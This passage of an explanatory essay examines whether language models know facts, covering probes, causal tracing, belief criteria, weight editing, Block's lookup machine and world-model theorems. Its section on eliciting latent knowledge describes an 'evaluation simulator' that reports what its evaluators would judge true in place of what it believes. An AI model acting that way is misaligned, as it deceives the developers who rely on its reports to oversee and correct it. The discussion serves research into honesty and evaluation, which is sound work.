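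The model may not use the information that a probe reads. Suppose a state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the later layers set the log-odds of answering "true" to 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe that reads only h₂ classifies every statement correctly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the model's answer.

A causal test changes the state. The most common one is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

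- Run the model on the clean prompt, save its internal states, and note the probability of "Sweden".
- Run it on a corrupted prompt, for instance with random noise added to the numbers for "Astrid Lindgren", and note how far the probability falls.
- Run the corrupted prompt again, but copy in one saved state, at one word and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The share of the lost probability that the copied state restores is

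(P_patched − P_corrupted)/(P_clean − P_corrupted).

If "Sweden" has a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after patching, the patched state restores 35 of the 70 lost percentage points, or half. Repeating this for every word and layer maps where the model carries the information needed for the answer. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this version, called causal tracing, in 2022.

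The map's meaning depends on how the name is corrupted. Random noise destroys both the surname's Swedish sound and the information about which person it names, so a large fall in the probability of "Sweden" shows only that the answer depended on the name in some way. Replacing "Astrid Lindgren" with another Swedish-sounding name would be more informative because it keeps the Swedish sound. If "Sweden" stayed just as likely, the model didn't need information specific to Lindgren.

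Copying a state into the model tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, and deleting it tests whether the answer depends on it. The results can differ when a model has both a record of Lindgren's birthplace and a habit of answering from the surname, because the habit can supply "Sweden" once the record is gone. A deletion test alone could therefore miss the method that produced the answer, which is the one that matters under Nozick's revised condition.

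### Criteria for a belief

Even if a model uses a state, that doesn't make the state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation:

- Accuracy: a probe for the representation should be right about most claims that the model ought to have learned. Researchers test this on settled facts, since they need to know the answers themselves.
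- Coherence: the probe should give matching results for different wordings of a claim and opposite results for its negation, and it should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: a probe fitted to one subject, such as the locations of cities, should work on others, such as the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes as a change of belief would predict.

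A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were right about more than 80% of a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Other properties are harder to separate from truth. Nearly every settled fact is also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe for either property would look like a probe for truth.

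In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out three criteria for when a model's internal state represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a model should predict "are" after the word "People". If a researcher edits the state from plural to singular and "is" becomes more likely, the model was using that information, and the edited state now misrepresents the noun. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt versions of the first two criteria but consider the third redundant for belief, because a state that marks claims as true can always mark a false claim as true.

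Herrmann and Levinstein say that no comprehensive test of use exists yet. Use is easy to test for grammar because we know what the model should do with a plural, but what a system does with a belief also depends on its aims. A model that aimed to inform and one that aimed to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would give opposite answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark as partial evidence. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, and reversed the internal pattern that seemed to encode truth to see whether its answers got worse. But the pattern might only encode which word to say next, "True" or "False". Herrmann and Levinstein give an imaginary example that avoids this problem. A model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain, and a researcher pushes its representation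 of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the reason can't be a preference for the word "False", because that isn't one of the options.

These four criteria are for belief, not knowledge. A representation of Lindgren's birthplace could meet all of them even if the model had only guessed the birthplace from her surname.

### Three assumptions behind truth probes

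Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most truth probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single scale. A probe built on this assumption has to place every statement on the scale, even one about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false.

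Another assumption is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if Bissau never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no information either way. A probe trained to classify the statement as false may then reflect the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's. Researchers also usually assume that a model represents whether a sentence is true at its last word or full stop, although the model could do so only at an earlier word.

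Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that examines every word and has separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither". They tested it on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. It classified statements better than the common probes and transferred better from one subject to another. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites. One measure of how many dimensions they span averaged 1.93, whereas a single scale would give 1. But all the "neither" statements use invented names, so that detector may respond to unfamiliar words rather than to a lack of evidence. The researchers accept that these statements need further validation.

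They also tested whether the directions affect output. Given "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the model's state at the last word towards "true" or away from it, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right word, "Latvia", and of a random word of the same length. The effect specific to the right word is

(R⁺ − R⁻) − (C⁺ − C⁻),

where R is the change for the right word, C the change for the random word, and the signs give the direction of the push. Divided by the unexplained variation in the measurements, this came to 0.44 for the new probe's direction and 0.16 for a common probe based on average differences between true and false statements. For a third probe it was 0.41, nearly as high as the new one, even though that probe classified statements less well and transferred poorly. How well a probe reads truth is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the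 output.

The random word is a weak control. A push unrelated to truth could still raise the probability of "Latvia" relative to a random word by making the model more confident in its leading answer. "Estonia" would have been a harder comparison. The experiment also applies the push at the word "in", before there is a complete statement for the model to evaluate. It therefore shows that the direction can make a correct completion more likely, but does not show that the model uses an internal representation of whether the claim is true.

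### Right answers that never come out

A probe can also suggest that a model has information it doesn't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the difference between internal and expressed knowledge. They collected right and wrong answers to each question and calculated K, the share of all right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For expressed knowledge, an answer's score is based on the probability the model gives to writing it, or to replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. For internal knowledge, the score comes from a linear probe.

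In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
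| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairings of the two right answers with the four wrong ones, which Gekhman and colleagues count as perfect knowledge. That measure depends only on ranking. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so anyone who used it to accept or reject single answers at that threshold would reject all six.

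The study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Internal K was higher than expressed K for all three models and all four kinds of fact, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which did comparatively well when asked to judge answers. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A behavioural test that only counted the model's own answers would have missed these cases.

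The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on answers labelled right or wrong and gave the expressed measures no such training. None of the tested facts appeared in that training, so the probe didn't learn the answers from it. But their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible score based on the model's word probabilities, and they tried only three. A combination of those probabilities fitted to the same labels might narrow the gap.

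They also ran no intervention, so the model might not use the information even though a probe can read it, as with h₂ in the earlier example. They did show that people can use it, since choosing among the sampled answers with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

A high K doesn't rule out habits either. A probe could rank "Sweden" above other countries because of Lindgren's surname. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing kinds of fact that are hard to guess, such as who published a singer's records.

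### From the prompt or from training?

Some probes try to identify where an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) described one that distinguishes answers a model read in its prompt from answers it recalled from training. They took passages from Wikipedia and asked three small models, in three ways, for a name in each passage. If a model could supply the name without the passage, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to rely on its training. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage.

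The probes achieved macro-F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect and both kinds of answer have equal weight. Programs given only the text scored at most 0.68, so the wording of the passages revealed part of the difference but not most of it. A linear probe also correctly classified about 92% to 99% of answers in two other sets of questions without further training.

Brink and colleagues then tested the probes on misleading prompts. For questions a model could answer from memory, they supplied an unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe was right 72% of the time, but a more complex one fell to 54%, close to chance. With unrelated passages in general, the probe classified 92% of answers as coming from training, so it wasn't just detecting that the prompt contained a passage. When both sources could have supplied the answer, it classified 87% as coming from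 the passage. The 87% figure has no independent check because nobody knew which source the model had used.

Errors were more common when the model used the wrong source. When the answer had to come from training, relying on an irrelevant passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%. But many answers from the right source were also wrong.

The probe's "training" category covers both stored facts and guesses based on learned patterns. If a model had answered "Sweden" because of a person's surname, it would have passed the memory check, and the researchers would have treated its answer as recalled. Such a probe could detect when a chatbot ignores a document it was given, but it wouldn't distinguish knowing a birthplace from guessing it well.

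### Record, habit or guess?

Saynova and colleagues tried most directly to draw that distinction. They built four groups of completions for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, and used causal tracing to test whether the models' internal processing differed between the groups. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, and the results for the Llama models supported the same conclusions.

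| Group | Example | How they selected it | Where restoring a state helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | Well-known subject, correct answer, stable across wordings, no cue found | Last word of the name, middle layers |
| Habit | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan | Invented subject, stable answer, one kind of cue found | No single place |
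| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia | Obscure subject, answer given in only one wording | Last word of the prompt, late layers |
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | Wikipedia sentence that doesn't ask for a fact | Last word of the prompt, late layers |

They searched for three kinds of cue. They checked for name cues by asking the model in which country or city a name is common, and flagged the completion if the model's answers included the one it had given. They checked for cues in the prompt's wording by replacing the name with "he", "she" or "it". GPT-2 XL said that the invented Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada, and it suggested the same country when the prompt contained no name. The third cue was overlap in spelling between the name and the answer, as when the model said that Olre Hellspirit was originally from Hell. They measured fame by the number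 of views the subject's Wikipedia page received in 2019.

Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that models retrieve facts in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. Saynova and colleagues found a clear peak there only in the recall group. When they mixed recall, habit and guesses in about equal parts, the peak reappeared in the average, even though two-thirds of the completions didn't show it on their own. A researcher who traces every correct answer together could therefore conclude that a model recalls facts when it often doesn't.

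The differences were large enough to classify individual completions. Saynova and colleagues trained a small network on the tracing results, and it identified the right group 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Errors between recall and habit matter most for the question of knowledge. With GPT-2 XL, the network classified 180 of 250 recalled answers correctly and labelled 52 as habit. It also labelled 28 of 250 habitual answers as recall. It confused the two less often with the smaller Llama model, where it classified 218 recalled answers correctly, labelled 17 as habit, and labelled 23 habitual answers as recall.

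The groups differ in more than how the model produced the answer. The recall group contains famous subjects and the habit group contains invented ones, so the network may have learned to recognise familiar names. Only the recall group had to be correct, and the invented subjects have no correct answers. The tracing results also changed when the researchers compared answers with high and low probabilities, which suggests that some of the differences reflect confidence. A better test of the surname habit would use real people about whom a model gives the wrong answer that their surname suggests, as BERT did with Daniel Ceccaldi. The error would show that the model had relied on the surname, and the researcher could choose people who are equally famous across the groups.

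In a second experiment, Saynova and colleagues blocked attention between the subject's name and the last word of the prompt, nine layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the probability of the answer by as much as 80% for recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. It had little effect for habit, which is strange if the model infers a country from a name. The habit group mixed two kinds of cue, which partly explains this. Blocking the name slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names and raised that of answers based on wording. The drop for name-based answers is still smaller than expected, and the researchers say it needs further analysis. Information about the name may have reached the last word through the words in between, which the experiment did not block.

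Adding noise to the name was a good way to find answers that didn't depend on it. Among the 1,209 GPT-2 XL completions that earlier researchers had treated as recall, the noise raised the probability of the answer in 22 cases. Most of these came from prompts whose other words suggest an answer, such as "is affiliated with the religion of", which the model always completed with "Islam". However, this method can't show whether an answer depends on the surname alone or on knowledge of the person.

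The four groups came from the model's answers, the fame of the subjects and the search for cues. If those methods misclassified a habit as recall, the network learned that mistake. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed some cues.

### Two facts in one answer

If a model has a record of a fact, it should be able to combine that fact with others. Researchers test this with prompts that join two facts. One such prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and that the 1984 games were in the United States. It could also output "United States" because that country appears often in texts about her.

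In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier test were open to shortcuts of this kind. They built a new set of 7,232 questions in which the person or place named never appears alongside the answer in any of about 4.8 billion public documents. These documents stand in for the models' own training text, which is mostly secret. They also removed questions that a model might answer without using the name at all. They scored each model only on questions where it knew both separate facts, and counted a correct answer only if the model gave it without writing down the intermediate step.

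The best of the 41 models succeeded about 80% of the time when the intermediate step was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located. These models succeeded only 5% or 6% of the time when it was a year. The 80% figure is based on only 166 of the 7,232 questions, while 6,975 go through a year. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did much better and the type of intermediate step mattered less.

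The failures with years are therefore poor evidence that the models lacked the facts, since they could state each one and often combined them when they wrote out the steps. Piccinini and Hetherington hold that a knower must be able to use a fact when needed, so on their view it matters whether the model is allowed to write out the steps. The successes with countries are more informative, because a habit that links the name directly to the answer is unlikely when the two never appear together. But the first step could still come from a habit. For example, a model could guess Sweden from an author's surname and then name the Swedish national anthem.

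Yang and colleagues found that models more often formed an internal representation of the intermediate answer on the kinds of question they did well on, but this is a correlation. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), went further, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It first tested whether the description made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally. It then tested whether strengthening that recall made the model's answer more consistent with what it knew about his mother. For some kinds of question, more than 80% of prompts showed both steps. On average, the evidence was strong for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at recalling the intermediate name but no better at using it. All of these models are now old, and later ones may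 behave differently.

### Editing a stored fact

Patching changes an internal state during one run, while weight editing changes the model permanently. For example, an edit can adjust some of the model's weights so that it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Denmark". If the model used a single record of her birthplace for every purpose, one would expect the edit to also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact, such as what the capital of her country of birth is.

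Edits often fail to spread in this way. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which changing one fact didn't change the two-step answers that should follow from it. They suggest that the model may have learned the complex fact separately. If it has a direct link between Lindgren and Stockholm, for example, editing her country of birth leaves that link untouched. The edited model would then say that she was born in Denmark but that the capital of her birth country is Stockholm. This could mean that the model never used the original "Sweden" for other purposes, or that the edit was crude and changed only how the model completes one kind of sentence. The second explanation has some support from Slocum and colleagues, who found that training on documents implanted facts much more thoroughly than direct editing did.

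In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that causal tracing, which is used to find the layer where a model holds a fact, is a poor guide to which layers are best to edit. Restoring one layer's activations may be enough to recover a fact after the input has been corrupted, but editing a different layer may change the output just as easily. Saynova and colleagues similarly argue that tracing can correctly identify where a model retrieves a fact without identifying the best place to alter it.

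So a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored where the researcher made the change. Like training on altered documents, it also doesn't show that the model had a record of the fact to begin with.

### Closed models, few facts and no threshold

These tests need access to a model's weights and internal states, which the developers of most leading commercial models don't provide. The internal experiments by Gekhman, Savcisens, Saynova, Brink and their colleagues all used open models with at most about 14 billion weights. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that their findings may not extend to larger or closed models. A developer could run these tests on its own systems, but outsiders would have to trust the results unless the developer gave them access.

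The tests are also slow and narrow. Gekhman and colleagues needed 1,000 answers to each question, a judgement of each answer and several ways of scoring it, so they used only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Most of the studies use facts that link one named thing to another, such as a city and its country. It is unclear how to trace an answer about the causes of a war, which depends on many facts and may be partly right. Probes don't carry over between models, so Brink and colleagues needed a new one for each model, and retraining a model often means building another.

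Researchers have not agreed on how strong the evidence has to be. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria can be met to different degrees, and they set no minimum for any of them. Even on Saynova and colleagues' carefully selected examples, about one in five of the GPT-2 XL answers that the network labelled as recall belonged to another group. If restoring a record of Lindgren's birthplace brings back only half of the lost probability of "Sweden", the rest may come from her surname. The answer would then have two causes, so there would be no single method to assess under an account of knowledge that depends on how reliable or truth-sensitive the method was.

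## Could any behavioural test settle the question?

Few outsiders can run causal tests on the leading commercial models, so it would be useful if a model's answers alone could show that it knows things. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that no test of answers alone, however long or clever, could establish intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. His conclusion is about intelligence, but similar reasoning applies to knowledge.

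### A machine that looks everything up

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block formulated a stricter behavioural definition without them, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then imagined programmers who write out every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on for the rest of the hour.

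The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it meets the definition. But it only looks up strings, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would count Martians who behaved like people as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, but he thinks looking up strings is too simple to qualify.

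McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that programmers might not have to think up the table's replies. If someone had written a program that fully modelled a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table of its responses to every possible hour of input. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and if the original had thoughts, it isn't obvious that the table would have none. This weakens Block's example, but it doesn't show that a behavioural test could settle the question, since nobody could tell from the table's replies how it was made.

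The machine is also a weaker counterexample for knowledge than for intelligence. If it answers "Sweden" because a programmer checked where Astrid Lindgren was born, it has a record of the fact, and a language model that recalls a birthplace is looking something up too. But the same form of argument still applies to knowledge. If two systems could answer every question identically by different methods, and knowledge depends on the method, their answers can't show which of them has knowledge.

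### The reply from size

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible 20-word questions, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so the figure exaggerates the difficulty. Block cites an estimate that 10³⁰ sentences of 20 words are grammatical and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A large data centre could store short answers to 10¹⁵ questions, although writing them at one a second would take about 32 million years. Storing the answers becomes infeasible when the questions form a conversation. An hour of conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

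Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine using memorized replies could keep up a conversation under the laws of physics. He assumed that speech carries 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or about 17 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a machine that can store N bits runs out after about log₂(N)/17 seconds. He generously allowed one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Even a machine the size of the universe would then last only 37 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross it, and the largest machine that could still reply in time would last about 27 seconds. With a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius would last less than 6 seconds.

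Block had anticipated this kind of objection. He replied that a definition of intelligence must hold in every conceivable case, so his machine only needs to be logically possible. He added that anyone who amends the definition to exclude enormous tables concedes his point, because the amendment restricts what goes on inside the system.

In an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but denies that this internal condition is out of a test's reach. A system that passes a long enough test in the actual universe can't be relying on a complete table, because no such table could exist. Shieber also shows how a sample of answers can support a conclusion about a general capacity. Suppose a judge draws k questions at random from all the possible ones, and the system gets more than 75% of them right. If it could really answer no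 more than half of all the questions, the probability of this result would be below

e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

This protects open-ended tests, in which the judge can ask anything, but not a fixed public benchmark of 10,000 questions. At 100 bytes per entry, a table of all the answers needs one megabyte. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16,000 megabytes, so it would have plenty of room for the table, and contamination could put the answers there by accident. Shieber's formula doesn't help, because it assumes that the system's success on the sample is representative, whereas a table of these 10,000 answers would score 100% on the benchmark and fail almost every other question. Writing new questions for each test, or keeping them secret, would solve this particular problem.

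An open-ended test still rules out only complete memorisation. Block suggested that a much smaller table combined with a bag of tricks might converse as well as most people do, since people get bored and misread things. Language models are more like this hybrid than like the complete table. A habit of guessing birthplaces from surnames takes very little storage and supplies an answer for any name, including names nobody has had. A random sample of questions would show how often the habit gives the right answer, but not when the model relies on it.

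### The weather reporter

Even if a system has beliefs, its answers may not report them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* whether developers could ensure that a system reports its beliefs by rewarding right answers. Paul Christiano and two colleagues set out this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021.

In the main example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They can check its answers about these measurements against the reports. They also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The system may be able to infer this, because sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have only the reports, so they can't check its answer directly. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true,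 and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable.

Suppose all the training reports come from a region where warm, dry days are always sunny. The developers mark "sunny" as right for those days and never make a mistake. An honest system would get full marks, and so would what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, a system that works out what the developers would judge true and says that. Then a report arrives from a region where warm, dry days are often hazy, and both systems correctly infer from the wind speed that this day was hazy. The honest system says it wasn't sunny, but the evaluation simulator says it was, because the developers would have judged it sunny.

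The proof shows more generally that a system earns the same reward for saying what is true as for saying what the evaluator would judge true, as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The two goals require different answers in any situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that could produce any system with the best possible results in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them, it earns the highest reward by repeating them. Under some further conditions, every fully capable system will then be an evaluation simulator.

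The impossibility theorem for perfect feedback rests on these assumptions:

- The system has beliefs, which Friedl and colleagues represent as a causal model, meaning a set of variables with the probabilities and causal links between them.
- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly asks for the value of one of them.
- The evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation.
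- The training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training.

The theorem depends on the assumption that training is indifferent between equally successful systems. Friedl and colleagues say more broadly in their abstract that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a real training method might favour one of two equally successful systems, for instance because it is easier to learn. If the method always favoured honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply. There is no general reason to expect this, since simulating the evaluator could be easier to learn. The theorem also shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is.

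The theorem does not prove that benchmarks can't detect knowledge. It assumes that a system has beliefs and concerns whether the system reports them, whereas benchmark users want to find out whether the system knows anything, and they test it without training it. But one step in the proof also applies to benchmarks, which is that two systems that give the same answers to every question in a test get the same score. If the answer key is entirely correct, the score can't distinguish a system that reports accurate beliefs from one that predicts the key.

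To separate them, a tester needs questions that the evaluators would get wrong but the tester can get right. Friedl and colleagues' other main example, a system that judges whether computer code is correct, suggests a way to do this. A tester could hide a bug too subtle for ordinary reviewers to notice. A system that reported the bug would not be simulating those reviewers, although it might still be simulating the tester.

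### What success in many situations requires

Other theorems are more encouraging for behavioural tests. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent (a system that makes choices in pursuit of a goal) can succeed across enough changes in its environment only if it has learned how that environment works. These changes include fixing a variable's value, shifting it by a fixed amount, or adding noise. An agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. If an agent has zero regret after every such change and every random mixture of them, a researcher can reconstruct the environment's causal links and probabilities from the agent's choices. If its regret is small, the reconstruction has an error roughly proportional to the regret.

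The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best choice switches. Take an agent that carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, and call the ordinary chance of rain r. An experimenter who can control the weather announces that it will rain for certain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course. The total chance of rain is then

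q + (1 − q)r.

If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 20%, then 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so r is 37.5%. An agent with the wrong value for r would switch at the wrong point and sometimes get wet or carry the umbrella for nothing. The experimenter could work out how much clouds affect the chance of rain by repeating the procedure with clouds forced to be present or absent.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The agent's choice must not affect the parts of the environment that determine how well it does, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This excludes most tasks in which an agent changes its surroundings, though Friedl and colleagues cite a later, partial extension to such cases. Some change in the environment must alter the best choice, or the agent could succeed while ignoring the environment. The experimenter must also know what the agent is trying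 to achieve. Even when these conditions are met, the theorem fails for a few finely balanced environments, where a variable has no effect on average results.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. They show that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, a researcher can use its behaviour to work out how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

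A choice between goals can reveal such a probability, much as the umbrella did. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. Before ten pulls, the agent has to choose whether to aim for the door opening more than k times or at most k times. If it chooses well, and picks "more than 6" over "at most 6" but "at most 7" over "more than 7", the probability that a pull opens the door must be between about 65% and 74%. More pulls would narrow the range.

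However, an optimal agent that considers only its next step doesn't need to learn these probabilities. An ordinary benchmark question resembles this exception because the task ends when the model answers. Later work has relaxed some of the other conditions. For example, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

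None of these theorems shows that any existing language model performs well enough for them to apply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to build world models for language agents, and notes that there is still no general-purpose model of the environments in which those agents work. This concerns tools for simulating environments, so it is only weak evidence about what the agents themselves have learned. The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest taxi routes clearly doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, since it handled detours badly. Current chat models are far more capable, but a high score on the changes researchers happened to try doesn't guarantee low regret on all the others. A system that doesn't meet the conditions may still have learned a model of its environment, but the theorems can't prove it.

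### Having a model and reporting it

Friedl and colleagues' result is compatible with these theorems, and they use Richens and Everitt's in some of their own proofs. The evaluation simulator in the weather example knows as much about the weather as the honest system does. If it also had to choose clothes for someone going outside, its choices could show that it had inferred the haze, but it would still tell the developers that the day was sunny. Rich behaviour can therefore show that a system has a model of its environment without showing that a particular answer reports it.

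Richens and Everitt's theorem also doesn't require the agent to store its model in any particular form. A table like Block's that listed the best choice after every possible change in the environment would meet the theorem's conditions, and a researcher could reconstruct the environment's causal structure from its entries. The theorem guarantees that this structure can be recovered from the agent's choices, but it doesn't establish whether the agent uses anything we would recognise as a model to make them.

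Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices also requires knowing its goal. Suppose the agent in the umbrella example dislikes carrying an umbrella and takes one only when the chance of rain is above 70%. If it switches at the same point as before, then 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.7, and its estimate of r is 62.5%, not 37.5%. The same choice fits two different combinations of belief and goal, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

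In this simple case, the experimenter could solve the problem by setting the probability of rain directly and finding the probability at which the agent takes the umbrella. It is much harder to distinguish a system that aims at the truth from one that aims at the evaluator's approval, because the experimenter has to find a situation in which the true answer differs from the one the evaluator would approve. If the experimenter is also the evaluator, the experimenter is mistaken in exactly those situations.

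### If no possible behaviour differs

Some philosophers would say that the problem disappears if we consider everything a system could do. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge of the language as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms. One could extend this to knowledge of facts and argue that if two systems would say and do the same things in every possible situation, they must know the same things.

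This argument is better than it may seem, because most supposed counterexamples involve a difference in possible behaviour. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones would soon struggle if he had to play one of them alone. The surname habit likewise fails for French speakers with Italian-sounding names. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, claims that even his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. An interpretationist, who thinks that a system's beliefs are whatever best explains its behaviour, can easily accept the argument as it applies to belief.

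The argument is of little help to test designers, because no test covers every possible situation. Two systems that have given the same answers to every question so far may differ on the next one, and knowing how they produce their answers can help predict when they will differ.

The strongest reason to doubt that a behavioural test could settle the question is that knowledge also depends on how a belief came to match the facts, and this may make no difference to anything the system would do. Suppose one team teaches a model an author's country of birth by training it on documents based on the author's birth record, using the method Slocum and colleagues used to teach false claims. Another team picks a country at random, happens to pick the right one, and by coincidence writes exactly the same documents. If the teams train identical models in the same way, the trained models will have identical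 weights and behave identically in every situation.

Yet only the model trained on documents based on the birth record meets Nozick's condition. If the author had been born in another country, the record would have named that country and so would the model. Drawing lots would still have produced the same country, so the other model's answer wouldn't have changed. We make the same distinction between people. If a textbook's birthplaces were chosen by lot, a pupil who learns from it doesn't know where a writer was born, even if the book happens to be right and the pupil gives the same answers as a classmate with a properly researched textbook.

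A defender of the behavioural view could object that the difference lies in the training documents and not in the models. That is true, but the difference between someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock and someone who reads it from a working one also lies in the clock, and few people would say that the first person knows the time. To find out which of the two models knows the author's birthplace, a researcher would have to investigate where the training documents came from.
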